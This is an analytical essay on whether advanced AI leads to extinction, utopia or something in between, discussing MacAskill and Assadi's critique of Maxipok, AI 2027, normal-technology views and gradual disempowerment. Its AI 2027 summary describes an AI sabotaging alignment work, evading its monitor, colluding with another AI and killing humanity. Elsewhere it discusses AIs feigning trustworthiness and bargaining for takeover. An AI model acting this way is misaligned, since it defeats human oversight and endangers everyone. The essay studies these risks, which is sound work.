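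An example with invented numbers shows how leaving out boredom could do so much damage. Suppose engineers list everything that makes an hour of life good, such as pleasure, love, beauty and understanding, and use the list to score hours from 0 to 100. They tell a superintelligence to give each person the highest total it can, but forget to mention that people want variety. A long life has about 500,000 waking hours. If a good, varied life averages 60 an hour, it scores 30 million. But the AI finds one perfect hour worth 100 and makes everyone repeat it 500,000 times, which scores 50 million, two-thirds more than the varied life. A person who sees no value in the repeats would give the repeated life only 100 points, for the first hour.

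A weak AI with the same goal might do a lot of good, because it could only make a few hours better. An AI powerful enough to achieve the goal exactly as stated would cause the disaster.

If each repeat in the example kept half its value, the repeated life would score about 25 million, only a sixth less than the varied one. The fragility argument therefore depends on the other values being worth little without the missing one. If each value contributes its own share, losing one is much less catastrophic. Yudkowsky thought there was more than one value whose omission would be fatal, but not that every omission would be. *In Praise of Boredom* lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three most important things to keep. Without consciousness, a civilization might make wonderful discoveries with nobody to enjoy them.

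The economist Robin Hanson read these arguments as they came out and was not persuaded. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that people judge evolution's path by the values it gave them, so that path naturally looks lucky to them.

Boredom may also be harder to lose than Yudkowsky thought. Animals with long lives and changing surroundings have to keep learning, and boredom pushes them to do it. If many AIs had to compete, any that stopped exploring would fall behind. Yudkowsky answers that an AI could explore exactly as much as was useful and then repeat the best thing it had found. Someone who expects lasting competition between AIs is rejecting the claim that a single AI would have the power to impose its goal on everything. But even if competition preserved curiosity, it might not preserve sympathy.

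The example is also dated because developers no longer need to write out a list of human values by hand. A language model picks up the idea of boredom, along with most other human ideas, from the text it reads. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that such a model understands human concepts fairly well, but they worry that later training distorts them. A model might learn, for example, that a false statement is not dishonest if it is just a convenient turn of phrase. In this version of the argument, developers remember to include honesty, but the AI ends up with a less restrictive version of it. It is hard to say how far such distortions would go, or how many of them would ruin the future.

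### The same power with the right goals

The hopeful half of the argument is that a superintelligence able to overcome every human defence could presumably also make great progress against cancer. Amodei (2026), whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and create "a world of abundance and empowerment" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*).

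Amodei's forecast is for AI in general, and he doesn't say that it requires superintelligence. It does depend on a shortage of good ideas being the main thing that holds medicine back. But patients still have to take a drug for years before anyone knows whether long-term use is safe, and a regulator still has to approve it. In *AI 2027*, new medicines arrive weekly, but approval is "excruciatingly slow" even though it is faster than ever before.

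Ending poverty also requires people to share the wealth. Puri (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Everyone Rich and Provide Better Healthcare*, reports Musk's prediction that AI and robots will bring high incomes for everyone, but notes that it is uncertain whether people will share the benefits fairly. An AI that obeyed its owners perfectly could make them very rich and leave everyone else no richer. A critic can therefore accept the whole argument about AI's danger and still doubt that controlling AI is enough for paradise. It is a further question whether every future in which humanity survives would be nearly as good as possible, as the claim that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy implies.

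### The balance beam

Tim Urban gave the best-known picture of the two extremes in 2015 on his blog, Wait But Why. He imagined every species walking along a balance beam, with extinction on one side and immortality, meaning permanent safety from extinction, on the other. Sooner or later another species, a change in the environment or an asteroid shakes the beam, and 99.9% of all species have fallen into extinction. None has fallen into immortality, because none has been intelligent enough. Urban thought superintelligence would probably knock humanity off the beam to one side or the other.

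Urban credits the idea to Bostrom, who calls extinction an attractor state, meaning a state that species tend to fall into and never leave. Bostrom thinks species immortality is another attractor state, but an asteroid can push a species only towards extinction.

The balance beam argument is more convincing about the distant future than about the next few decades. If in each century humanity has a 1% chance of falling off on the side of extinction and a 1% chance of falling off on the side of immortality, the chance that it is still on the beam is 98% after one century and about 1.8% (0.98^200) after 200 centuries. So two attractors can make an extreme outcome almost inevitable eventually, even if it is unlikely in any one century. Concluding that the fall will come soon also requires the claim that superintelligence is near and will be powerful enough to cause it.

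Extinction is also the more stable of the two states, because it lasts without any further effort. An immortal species would have to keep preventing wars, accidents and the creation of hostile AIs. A superintelligence might do this, provided its own goals never changed for the worse.

According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect extinction generally believe that switching on a misaligned superintelligence is irreversible, because nobody could regain control of it or change its goals afterwards. A superintelligence with good goals might be more willing to let people correct it. Paradise would then be easier to undo than doom, which is fortunate, since people might find mistakes in its design.

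Some people who take the danger very seriously think society can avoid an irreversible step for a long time. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040. The group thinks it would otherwise arrive in 2030. As Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan, the United States and China make a verified deal and spend a cautious decade solving alignment while keeping the process reversible. If that is possible, whether the outcome is permanent depends partly on how people build superintelligence.

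### Two endings to one story

*AI 2027* has become the standard example of a single decision that leads to two very different futures. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain has handed most of its AI research to Agent-4 by September 2027. Agent-3, the older model that monitors it, then finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using some of its intelligence to sabotage that work. Other tests suggest that Agent-4 is thinking a lot about deception and takeover. The evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

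After a whistleblower tells the press, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The vote is 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the other. If the same ten people vote in both, two changed votes are enough to switch the outcome.

If the committee continues, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain. Agent-5 gives such good advice that officials come to depend on it. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty that is secretly a deal between themselves. By then humanity has cures for most diseases and has ended poverty. In 2030 the AI finds that people are in its way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

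If the committee slows down, researchers separate the copies of Agent-4 and ask each the same questions. The copies can no longer coordinate their answers, so they contradict each other. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, goes back to an older model and builds new AIs that reason in readable English. Superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, but it is aligned. Poverty ends, cures for many diseases follow, and people begin to settle the solar system.

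For a while, the two futures look much the same. A person living in 2029 would see disease and poverty disappearing in both, and could not tell from this whether the AI would kill them the following year. In the bad future, the AI uses its power to do good because it benefits from looking trustworthy.

The good ending falls short of paradise, especially for people outside the small committee that still controls the AIs. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee gives up that power or keeps it forever. A misaligned Chinese AI also secretly bargains for a share of the resources in space. Rodriguez and Cox sum up the scenario's outcomes as extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power".

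The vote decides the outcome only because of the scenario's other assumptions. One company has to be far enough ahead that it can delay. Its AI has to be misaligned, but the signs have to appear while people can still shut it down. Researchers then have to solve, in a few months, a problem they had been unable to solve before. The authors describe their assumptions about alignment in the good ending as optimistic.

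*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) changes two of these assumptions. It gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind, and it questions whether the company could shut Agent-4 down so easily. With several powerful AIs, the future no longer depends on one committee's decision about a single AI.

*AI 2027* is therefore a good explanation of how the future could split in two, but weak evidence that it will. Its authors first wrote the bad ending, which seemed most plausible to them, and then wrote the other to show a more hopeful way things could go. A story with only two endings can't show how likely a third is. The authors seem aware of this, since they said that *AI 2040* was meant to be detailed, in contrast to "high-level abstractions like doom or utopia".

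### How AI's leaders talk about it

The people who build AI have often spoken in these abstract terms. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published in early 2024, Amodei put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25%, and said that otherwise "it'll go not just fine, it'll go really, really great". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought at the time that AI would probably be great but that people must be careful not to destroy humanity. By 2025 he was talking about "superintelligence in the true sense of the word" and a "glorious future".

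Musk moves between the two extremes more than most. In July 2026 he told The Economist that the risk of catastrophe was above zero but that abundance for everyone was the most likely result, according to IT之家's *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview. He thought people perhaps shouldn't press a stop button even if they had one. When asked, he said he would board one of his own rockets even if it had a 10% to 20% chance of exploding. He also gave a short version of the four-step argument, saying that it was vain to imagine he could control an AI far more intelligent than himself, so the important thing was to give it the right values.

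In September, Senator Ted Cruz said Musk had told him that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of destroying humanity (TMZ, *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%*, 2026). On 2 December, Vedomosti's *Маск* (2026) reported that Musk had listed AI with natural disasters and world war as things that could always bring humanity close to extinction.

These statements show what the speakers believe, or want others to believe, but they add little to the argument. Axios rightly pointed out that the idea of AI either saving or destroying the world flatters the people who make AI, because it makes their work seem all-important. MIRI, however, has no product to sell, and it expects today's methods to lead to only one of the two extremes, extinction.

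Amodei still expects AI to be capable of "great good *and* great ill". But he now thinks it is a mistake to see building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, as he wrote in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He believes that careful training, testing and regulation can make the risks very small. This view is compatible with there being two extreme outcomes, because it concerns how likely each one is.

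MIRI also thinks people can change the odds, but wants them to do it by not building superintelligence yet. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) draws on MIRI's research to propose a treaty that would ban large training runs and set up an international body to enforce the ban. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, and that companies should instead slow down enough to steer the technology.

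## Whether every surviving future would be nearly as good as possible

Amodei and MIRI both want to lower the odds of catastrophe but disagree about how. Lowering the odds would be the only task if all futures that avoided catastrophe were about equally good. If some of those futures are ten times better than others, people also have reason to care which one they get.

### Bostrom's rule of thumb

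In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe, so each year of delay means a great many possible people never live. He still concluded that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed, because a delay loses only a little of that future, while a catastrophe loses nearly all of it.

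A year earlier, in *Existential Risks*, he had proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok. People acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Humanity could miss an OK outcome even without going extinct, for example if a superintelligence took control, made a worthless future, and kept some humans alive as we keep giant pandas.

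Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected that preventing catastrophe is only one way to change the far future. The framers of the US Constitution could easily have written a different one, and it has been hard to change ever since. If people today can make changes that last much longer than that, a small permanent improvement might be worth more than a small cut in risk. Extinction is a bigger problem than bad social norms, but whether working to prevent it does more good also depends on how hard each problem is and how many people are already working on it.

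Bostrom answered by email, and Beckstead published the reply with his essay. Bostrom joked that a philosopher can keep weakening a principle until it amounts to "do what is best", and can then rest, "having achieved perfect sterility". But he conceded that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If they vary continuously, people need a more complicated calculation. He gave two reasons to expect a sharp split: extinction is all or nothing, and there is "a thought" that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. The second reason is tentative, though much of the case for a sharp split depends on it.

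### A safer and worse world

The more complicated calculation is in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi. They compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which a person simply wastes the time or money. P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if people do avoid it. Counting catastrophe as zero, the action's gain is:

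(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The part before the plus sign is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, which MacAskill and Assadi call existential impact. The rest is the gain from making the surviving futures better, which they call trajectory impact. The whole formula simplifies to PxKx − PbKb, which is the chance of survival times the value of surviving after the action, minus the same product before it.

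They apply this to an imaginary world in which small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also lock in authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable for the rest of time. If Kb is 1, the gain from forming the government is:

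(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Someone following Maxipok would form the government anyway, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

The answer changes if the risk is above 5%, and it can also change if the danger lasts. At 1% per century, humanity's chance of surviving six centuries without the government is 0.99^6, or about 94%, which is worse than keeping 95% of the value for certain if nearly all of that value comes later. But people who refuse a world government now can still form one next century, while people who form a permanent one can't undo it. So the example shows that Maxipok can give the wrong answer, but not how often it would.

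### The assumption behind the rule

MacAskill and Assadi call the assumption that would rescue Maxipok "Dichotomy". It implies that, across possible futures, the difference humanity and its successors make to the value of the universe is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". That is, futures would cluster either near zero or at a very high value, and nobody could bring about one in between.

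To get from Dichotomy to Maxipok, they add that people can meaningfully change the chance of catastrophe, and that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the distance between clusters. They call these assumptions fairly innocuous, but together the assumptions are stronger than they seem. A future worth 95 and one worth 100 could easily belong to the same upper cluster, far from zero. Yet that difference made the world government a mistake, because the available cut in risk was only one percentage point. Maxipok is safe only if the upper cluster is narrow compared with the changes in risk that people can bring about.

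Dichotomy looks doubtful because a dictator with permanent control of the world could make the future almost anything from the worst possible to the best. MacAskill and Assadi still take the assumption seriously and look for reasons why futures might cluster.

### Whether survivors would converge

Bostrom suggested that good civilisations drift towards the best one. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity, where an object passing a planet either escapes or gets captured. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve something like 90%.

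The best argument for this is that extremely rich people might spend most of their money on doing good, even if they are rather selfish. Suppose a rather selfish person's satisfaction is ln(x) + y/1,000,000, where x is the number of dollars they spend on themselves and y is the number they spend on doing good. (The numbers are invented. Economists call this kind of preference quasilinear.) An extra dollar for themselves adds about 1/x, which shrinks as x grows, while an extra dollar for doing good always adds a millionth. So they spend their first million on themselves and everything else on doing good. If they have a billion dollars, they spend 99.9% of it on doing good. If future people are far richer than that, they might use nearly all the resources in the universe for good, even if their wish to do so is faint.

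MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wishes can never be fully satisfied either. A person might want to live as long as physics allows, or to collect star systems. One person's wish to be the richest is satisfied once they are, but if many people have that wish, they can compete forever. People who sincerely want to do good may be wrong about what is good, and fill their share of space with temples to their god. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing moral arguments because they suspect the arguments would change their mind.

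Present-day agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, points out that health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different values can all want more of them. The agreement may end once a civilisation has plenty of all three and has to decide how to use them. Someone who values only pleasant experience might want a future of uniform bliss. Someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what you want might see little value in that future, because blissful minds might want very little. Differences in values that hardly matter now could matter a great deal later, just as two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

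Past moral progress is a mixed precedent too. People who suffered discrimination often won their rights by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do that, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. Future engineers might design digital minds that never complain, however people treat them.

One reason to expect convergence is that people who want to do whatever is right, without being committed in advance to what that is, can share evidence and arguments and should move closer together as they do. This won't help people who simply want different things, such as more cathedrals or more forests. How much convergence to expect therefore depends on how many powerful people will be open-minded about what is right, which is very hard to guess.

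### Whether value has a ceiling

Perhaps the survivors don't need to converge, because a wide range of good futures are close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live on Earth or beyond it, free, peaceful and wonderfully happy, with hardly any animal suffering. They admit that, by their own common-sense intuitions, no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This suggests that value has an upper limit, and if that limit is low, nearly every decent civilisation that survives will get close to it.

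A ceiling also solves the St Petersburg puzzle, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every extra toss. The average prize is infinite, so someone who cared only about the average should pay any price to play. If there is a limit to how good a prize can be, the game is worth only a limited amount.

The problem is that the ceiling must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to reach, but well above the present world, or there would be little to gain from a long future. The ceiling would also have almost no practical effect if it applied to the whole universe and the universe contained vast numbers of alien civilisations. Everything humans ever do would then make only a tiny difference to the total. Over so short a stretch, a curve that bends towards a ceiling is almost straight, so doing twice as much good would still add about twice as much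 value.

A ceiling on humanity's own contribution avoids that problem but raises another about suffering. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, so there is no matching limit on how bad a future can be. There are roughly 10^22 star systems within reach. If happiness around one star is enough to get near the ceiling, then a universe devoted to suffering could be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Anyone who gave that universe more than a one in 10^22 chance would have to expect human survival to do more harm than good. On this view, promoting extinction might be among the best things a person could do, which is nearly the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

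Limiting how bad a future can be doesn't fix this, as Moorhouse and MacAskill show in *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the essays in *Better Futures*. Suppose one common-sense utopia gets a future more than halfway to the upper limit on value, and an equal amount of suffering gets it more than halfway to an equally distant lower limit. If we score the good and the bad separately, one star system of suffering among 10^22 happy ones cancels over half the value of the future. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the upper limit, a future can contain plenty of suffering and still score well. But if a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel a million galaxies of happiness, that future is no better than extinction, and adding one pleasant star system makes it nearly perfect.

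These are serious problems for every formula anyone has proposed, but perhaps not for the intuition. A common-sense utopia does seem to be most of what anyone could reasonably ask for, and this intuition may be right and the formulas wrong.

### Whether only the best counts

A much more demanding standard of value can also produce two peaks. MacAskill and Assadi use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be a computer that generates as much pleasure as possible per joule. Suppose valorium is over a thousand times better than nearly everything else that future people are likely to make. Then a civilisation that fills space with valorium has an enormously good future, and any other civilisation achieves almost nothing by comparison.

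This would give Dichotomy its two peaks, but survival would not be enough to reach the higher one. Common-sense utopia would belong to the lower peak, along with extinction. So would a future in which an aligned AI ended disease and poverty but did nothing more ambitious.

The evidence that the best things are so extreme comes partly from people's accounts of remarkable experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the happiness he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Taken literally, and assuming he meant five seconds, this implies that those seconds were about 60 million times better than ordinary ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men of exaggerating. In a survey with less extreme results, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience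 at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

Other evidence points the other way. People's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling adds about the same amount, and pleasure may work similarly. MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives and three days of the best possible experience followed by nearly ten years of feeling neutral. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the ten good years doesn't think the best possible experience is 1,200 times better than the best they have had. But they might be failing to imagine how good an experience could be. An animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a minute by dying but can't gain anything comparable that quickly, so evolution was more likely to produce terrible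 pain than overwhelming joy. Minds with a different origin might have joys as intense as our worst pains.

One bad argument for the valorium view is that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, but companies still make cars. The relevant comparison is between valorium and the things people are likely to make. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic about how they compare, which seems right.

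### Shared resources and mixed theories

Even if valorium is a thousand times better than anything else, the future might contain some of it and a lot of other things. If groups that want valorium control 30% of space, the future would have roughly 30% of the possible value, and other shares would give anything from zero to 100%. The initial division of space might last, because a group that holds a star system could probably defend it against much richer attackers, who would have to cross an enormous distance and find their targets. Individuals might also split their own fortunes between valorium and other things. MacAskill and Assadi think the possibility of such splits undermines Dichotomy, whether or not the best things are far better than everything else.

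Their argument works best when there are few groups. Suppose instead that ten thousand settlements decide independently, each with a 30% chance of choosing valorium. The share that chooses it will very probably be between 29% and 31%, so the surviving futures would again form a narrow peak. But the peak would be far from the best possible future, and someone could move all of it by persuading the settlers before they left, which Dichotomy rules out.

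MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty, since nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling or how good valorium would be. Someone who gives Dichotomy a 50% chance, and otherwise expects futures to be spread evenly, should spread half their probability across the whole range, including the futures between the peaks.

They point out that this does not follow, because the stakes may be higher under some theories than under others. Suppose the best future is worth 1,000 if Dichotomy is true, and that futures range evenly from 0 to 10 if it is false. On a scale that runs to 1,000, everything from 0 to 10 is near the bottom, so the mixture has two sharp peaks after all. A person who averages over the theories should then behave much as if Dichotomy were true.

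MacAskill and Assadi see no good reason to think that convergence or a ceiling would raise the stakes like this, and a ceiling might well lower them. Valorium does raise the stakes on some ways of comparing value between moral theories. But someone who lets a theory dominate because it makes the best things a thousand times better should give even more weight to a theory that makes them a hundred thousand times better, unless it is at least a hundred times less likely. The same reasoning then applies to a theory that makes them ten billion times better, and so on. As in the St Petersburg game, the average never settles on a finite value. This is a good reason to distrust the method, though philosophers haven't agreed on a better one.

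### How small the target is

Rejecting Dichotomy leaves open how good a typical surviving future would be. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill use "eutopia" for a future with at least 90% of the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach, and "mostly great" for one with at least 50%. They define these percentages through gambles, so a future is worth 50% if a guarantee of it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. The claim that most futures fall below half is therefore a strong one, since many of those futures would seem wonderful to anyone alive today.

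Moorhouse and MacAskill make this claim anyway, because one mistake might ruin an otherwise excellent future without the people living in it ever noticing. The citizens of a common-sense utopia could treat digital minds as software they own and give them far worse lives than necessary. Or they could give digital minds the vote and soon become a small minority in a society that no longer cares about anything distinctively human. They could also stay in one solar system although they could affect about 20 billion galaxies, which on some moral views would waste nearly all the value the future could have had. Often, every available option risks being a serious mistake on at least one reasonable moral view.

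One toy model calculates the value of a future by multiplying five numbers between 0 and 1, which might stand for things like happiness, freedom and diversity. If each number is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the average future is worth about 0.03 and a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half as much as the one at the 99.9th percentile.

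The result depends on multiplying the five numbers. If the future's value were their average instead, a typical future would score 0.5. In Yudkowsky's argument about boredom, how fragile value was depended on much the same choice between multiplying and averaging, and nobody has settled it. Some factors clearly multiply, since happiness per person is worth nothing if there are no people. It is less obvious that a happy and free society without much diversity is worth almost nothing.

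The model also leaves out people's efforts to reach a good future. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare eutopia to a small, remote, uninhabited island, which a ship can still reach if its crew want to get there and can navigate. They think the most likely route to a mostly great future is for some people to work out what is good and then trade with everyone else.

MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at under 1% of what it could be. These arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further thought lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and surviving futures score an average of 10 points out of 100, eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 10 = 2 points to the expected value. Leaving the risk unchanged and making every surviving future perfect would add 0.8 × 90 = 72 points, which is 36 times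 as much. Raising the average score from 10 to 12.5 would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

An average of 10% could mean that every surviving future is about 10% as good as possible, or that one in ten is nearly perfect and the rest are nearly worthless. In the second case, the distribution of value would have two peaks, but most surviving futures would be in the lower one.

### Catastrophes by another name

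A lock-in is an event that makes some values, institutions or distribution of power effectively permanent. A defender of Maxipok can replace Dichotomy with the weaker claim that most harmful lock-ins would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. Those lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes, so someone following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. Bostrom made a similar point in his email to Beckstead, writing that getting stuck forever in a "radically suboptimal state" is an existential risk.

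This is probably the best reply to MacAskill and Assadi, and *No Easy Eutopia* strengthens it. If values multiply, the world government's authoritarian control might remove far more than 5% of the future's value, and Maxipok would then correctly forbid it. But the reply only covers severe lock-ins. A future split evenly between a civilisation that uses its share superbly and one that wastes it would lose half its value, which is short of the 90% threshold. The reply also changes what Maxipok means in practice. If mediocre values are a catastrophe, then preventing catastrophe includes working on constitutions, the rights of digital minds and the division of space, which is most of what MacAskill and Assadi wanted people to do.

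Defenders can add that Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which one counterexample doesn't refute. A rule of thumb should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than people who follow something else. MacAskill and Assadi suggest working on any event where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. Their rule is more accurate in principle, but it is much harder to apply and harder for rivals to agree on. For example, the United States and China might both promise not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should govern it afterwards.

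MacAskill and Assadi disagree with the view that the effects of everything short of extinction fade in time. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, partly because an AI enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups and check its goals against the original. A dictator who expected to last ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and be in charge when such an AI arrived. The view they reject is also awkward for people who worry about AI. If only the end of civilisation had lasting effects, an AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation would make no lasting difference, and alignment would no longer be the top priority.

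MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that improving the surviving futures may be very hard, so he puts it only in the same range of priority as preventing catastrophe, despite the factor of 36. But preventing catastrophe isn't straightforward either. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of the paper, objected that Maxipok is little use to people who don't know how to lower the risk. Some would stop AI development, while others would press on in the hope of solving alignment before someone careless builds a badly aligned AI.

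## Outcomes between the extremes, and what forecasters expect

MacAskill and Assadi's in-between futures depend mostly on what people eventually do with space. Other writers expect an in-between future much sooner, because they doubt that any AI or its owner will become powerful enough to decide everyone else's future.

### Slow change

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and criticized both utopians and pessimists for tending to treat it as a separate species. A normal technology can still have large effects. Electricity transformed almost every industry, but the change took decades and people stayed in control of it.

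The argument depends on the steps between an invention and its effects. Narayanan lists four in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Some people start using the product, perhaps to make simple apps. Then people and organisations change how they work to take full advantage of it. If these steps take 2, 3, 5 and 20 years (invented figures), making the first one instant shortens the whole process only from 30 years to 28. The slow steps also cause larger losses as everything else speeds up. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) quotes an expert who pointed out that if global shipping grew dramatically, a bottleneck in the Suez Canal would become much more costly.

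Software is an early test. Narayanan writes that many companies have roughly reached the point where AI writes nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Many people had expected output to rise enormously and engineers to become obsolete. Narayanan expects most office jobs to change as software has. AI will take over any task that someone can specify, and people will do the essential but hard-to-specify work between those tasks.

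Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in July, now says the normal technology framework holds unless there is a sharp break, for example through recursive self-improvement, where AI builds its own better successors. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who started a research organisation together in November, call advanced AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, but expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They reject the view that superintelligence would simply remove the bottlenecks, which is more or less what happens in *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say it is hard to find a middle ground between that scenario and their own view.

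These bottlenecks are a better argument against a sudden paradise than against a sudden catastrophe. A hospital can take ten years to adopt a diagnostic tool, but an AI could break into its computers without the hospital adopting anything. Slow change can also lead to extreme outcomes. An economy that grows by 2% a year is about 52 times as large after two centuries. But slow change gives people time to notice mistakes and fix them.

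### Uneven abilities and bargains

*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, a short online essay, gives other reasons to expect a future that looks more like the present, with many groups compromising. Its author thinks that before any AI could permanently disempower humanity, weaker AIs will have changed the world and probably made it more resilient. The author also expects AI's abilities to stay uneven, so an AI that is superhuman at mathematics might not be superhuman at anything else.

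There is some evidence that AI's abilities are uneven. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, while Narayanan's team has found that AI agents lack creativity and judgement in open-ended research. But an AI wouldn't need every ability to take power. If it were brilliant at hacking and persuasion, being hopeless at plumbing wouldn't make people any safer.

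The same author thinks alignment may be fairly easy but doubts that people will use it for anything very ambitious, such as "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. On this view, companies build safe AIs and nobody dies, but customers use the AIs for ordinary things rather than to pursue the best possible future.

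The essay's last reason is that people may find it easier to trade with AIs than pessimists suppose. For example, people and an AI might compete for resources worth 100. If they fight, 30 is destroyed and the AI has a 60% chance of winning the remaining 70. On average, the AI would get 0.6 × 70 = 42 from fighting, and people would get 0.4 × 70 = 28. Any deal that gives the AI between 42 and 72 is better for both sides, and all such deals are far from doom or paradise.

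The bargain gets worse for people as the AI gets stronger. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning and the fight would destroy only 1% of the resources at stake, it can expect about 98% by fighting, so people can't hope for more than about 2%. People would have to make the deal while they were still strong and find a way to hold the AI to it later. But 2% of everything within humanity's reach could support a very pleasant civilisation, so an AI that kept even this deal might leave people better off than they are today.

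### Five worlds

Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, offer a wider menu. Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak are theoretical computer scientists, and two of their worlds are the familiar extremes: Singularia, where AIs act as benevolent gods, and Paperclipalypse, where they wipe people out. The other three are in between:

- In AI-Fizzle, progress runs out of steam, and AI becomes something like nuclear power, whose early promise remains mostly unfulfilled.
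- In Futurama, AI matters as much as the industrial revolution and does much more good than harm, but people still use it as a tool.
- In AI-Dystopia, the technology is about the same as in Futurama, but it brings mass surveillance and job losses, and a tiny elite gets rich.

Aaronson and Barak give no probabilities, and they say that humanity could move from one world to another. Of their worlds, AI-Fizzle has lost the most plausibility since they wrote, because AI can now prove hard theorems, an ability they included in their description of Futurama. Even if AI progress did stall, the stall might last only until somebody found a better method.

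They also point out that some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia, just as people disagree about whether modern civilisation has gone well. This is a problem for any graph that shows the value of the future on a single axis, because one person may score the future at 70 and another at 20 even though they expect exactly the same events.

AI-Dystopia is the in-between world most likely to become permanent. Tyrants have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and AI could remove that check. A regime that didn't have to fear disobedience might never fall, and its permanent rule would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

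In the comments under the post, Barak argued that powerful AIs would leave people alone, because no mind can predict the distant future and a cautious one would preserve other species in case they proved useful. Yudkowsky disagreed, and imagined an AI with thousands of small desires, none of which would require happy humans. Nine-tenths of them might be easy to satisfy, but the rest would use up all the nearby galaxies. Barak's argument gives an AI a reason to keep some people, but the AI might need only a few thousand in a reserve.

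### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how Futurama could also get worse without any AI seizing power. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI gets better and cheaper, each company and ministry has a reason to replace some of its people, and those that refuse fall behind. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. The losses also compound, because people with less economic power have less say in politics, and so less chance of changing the rules that are reducing their economic power.

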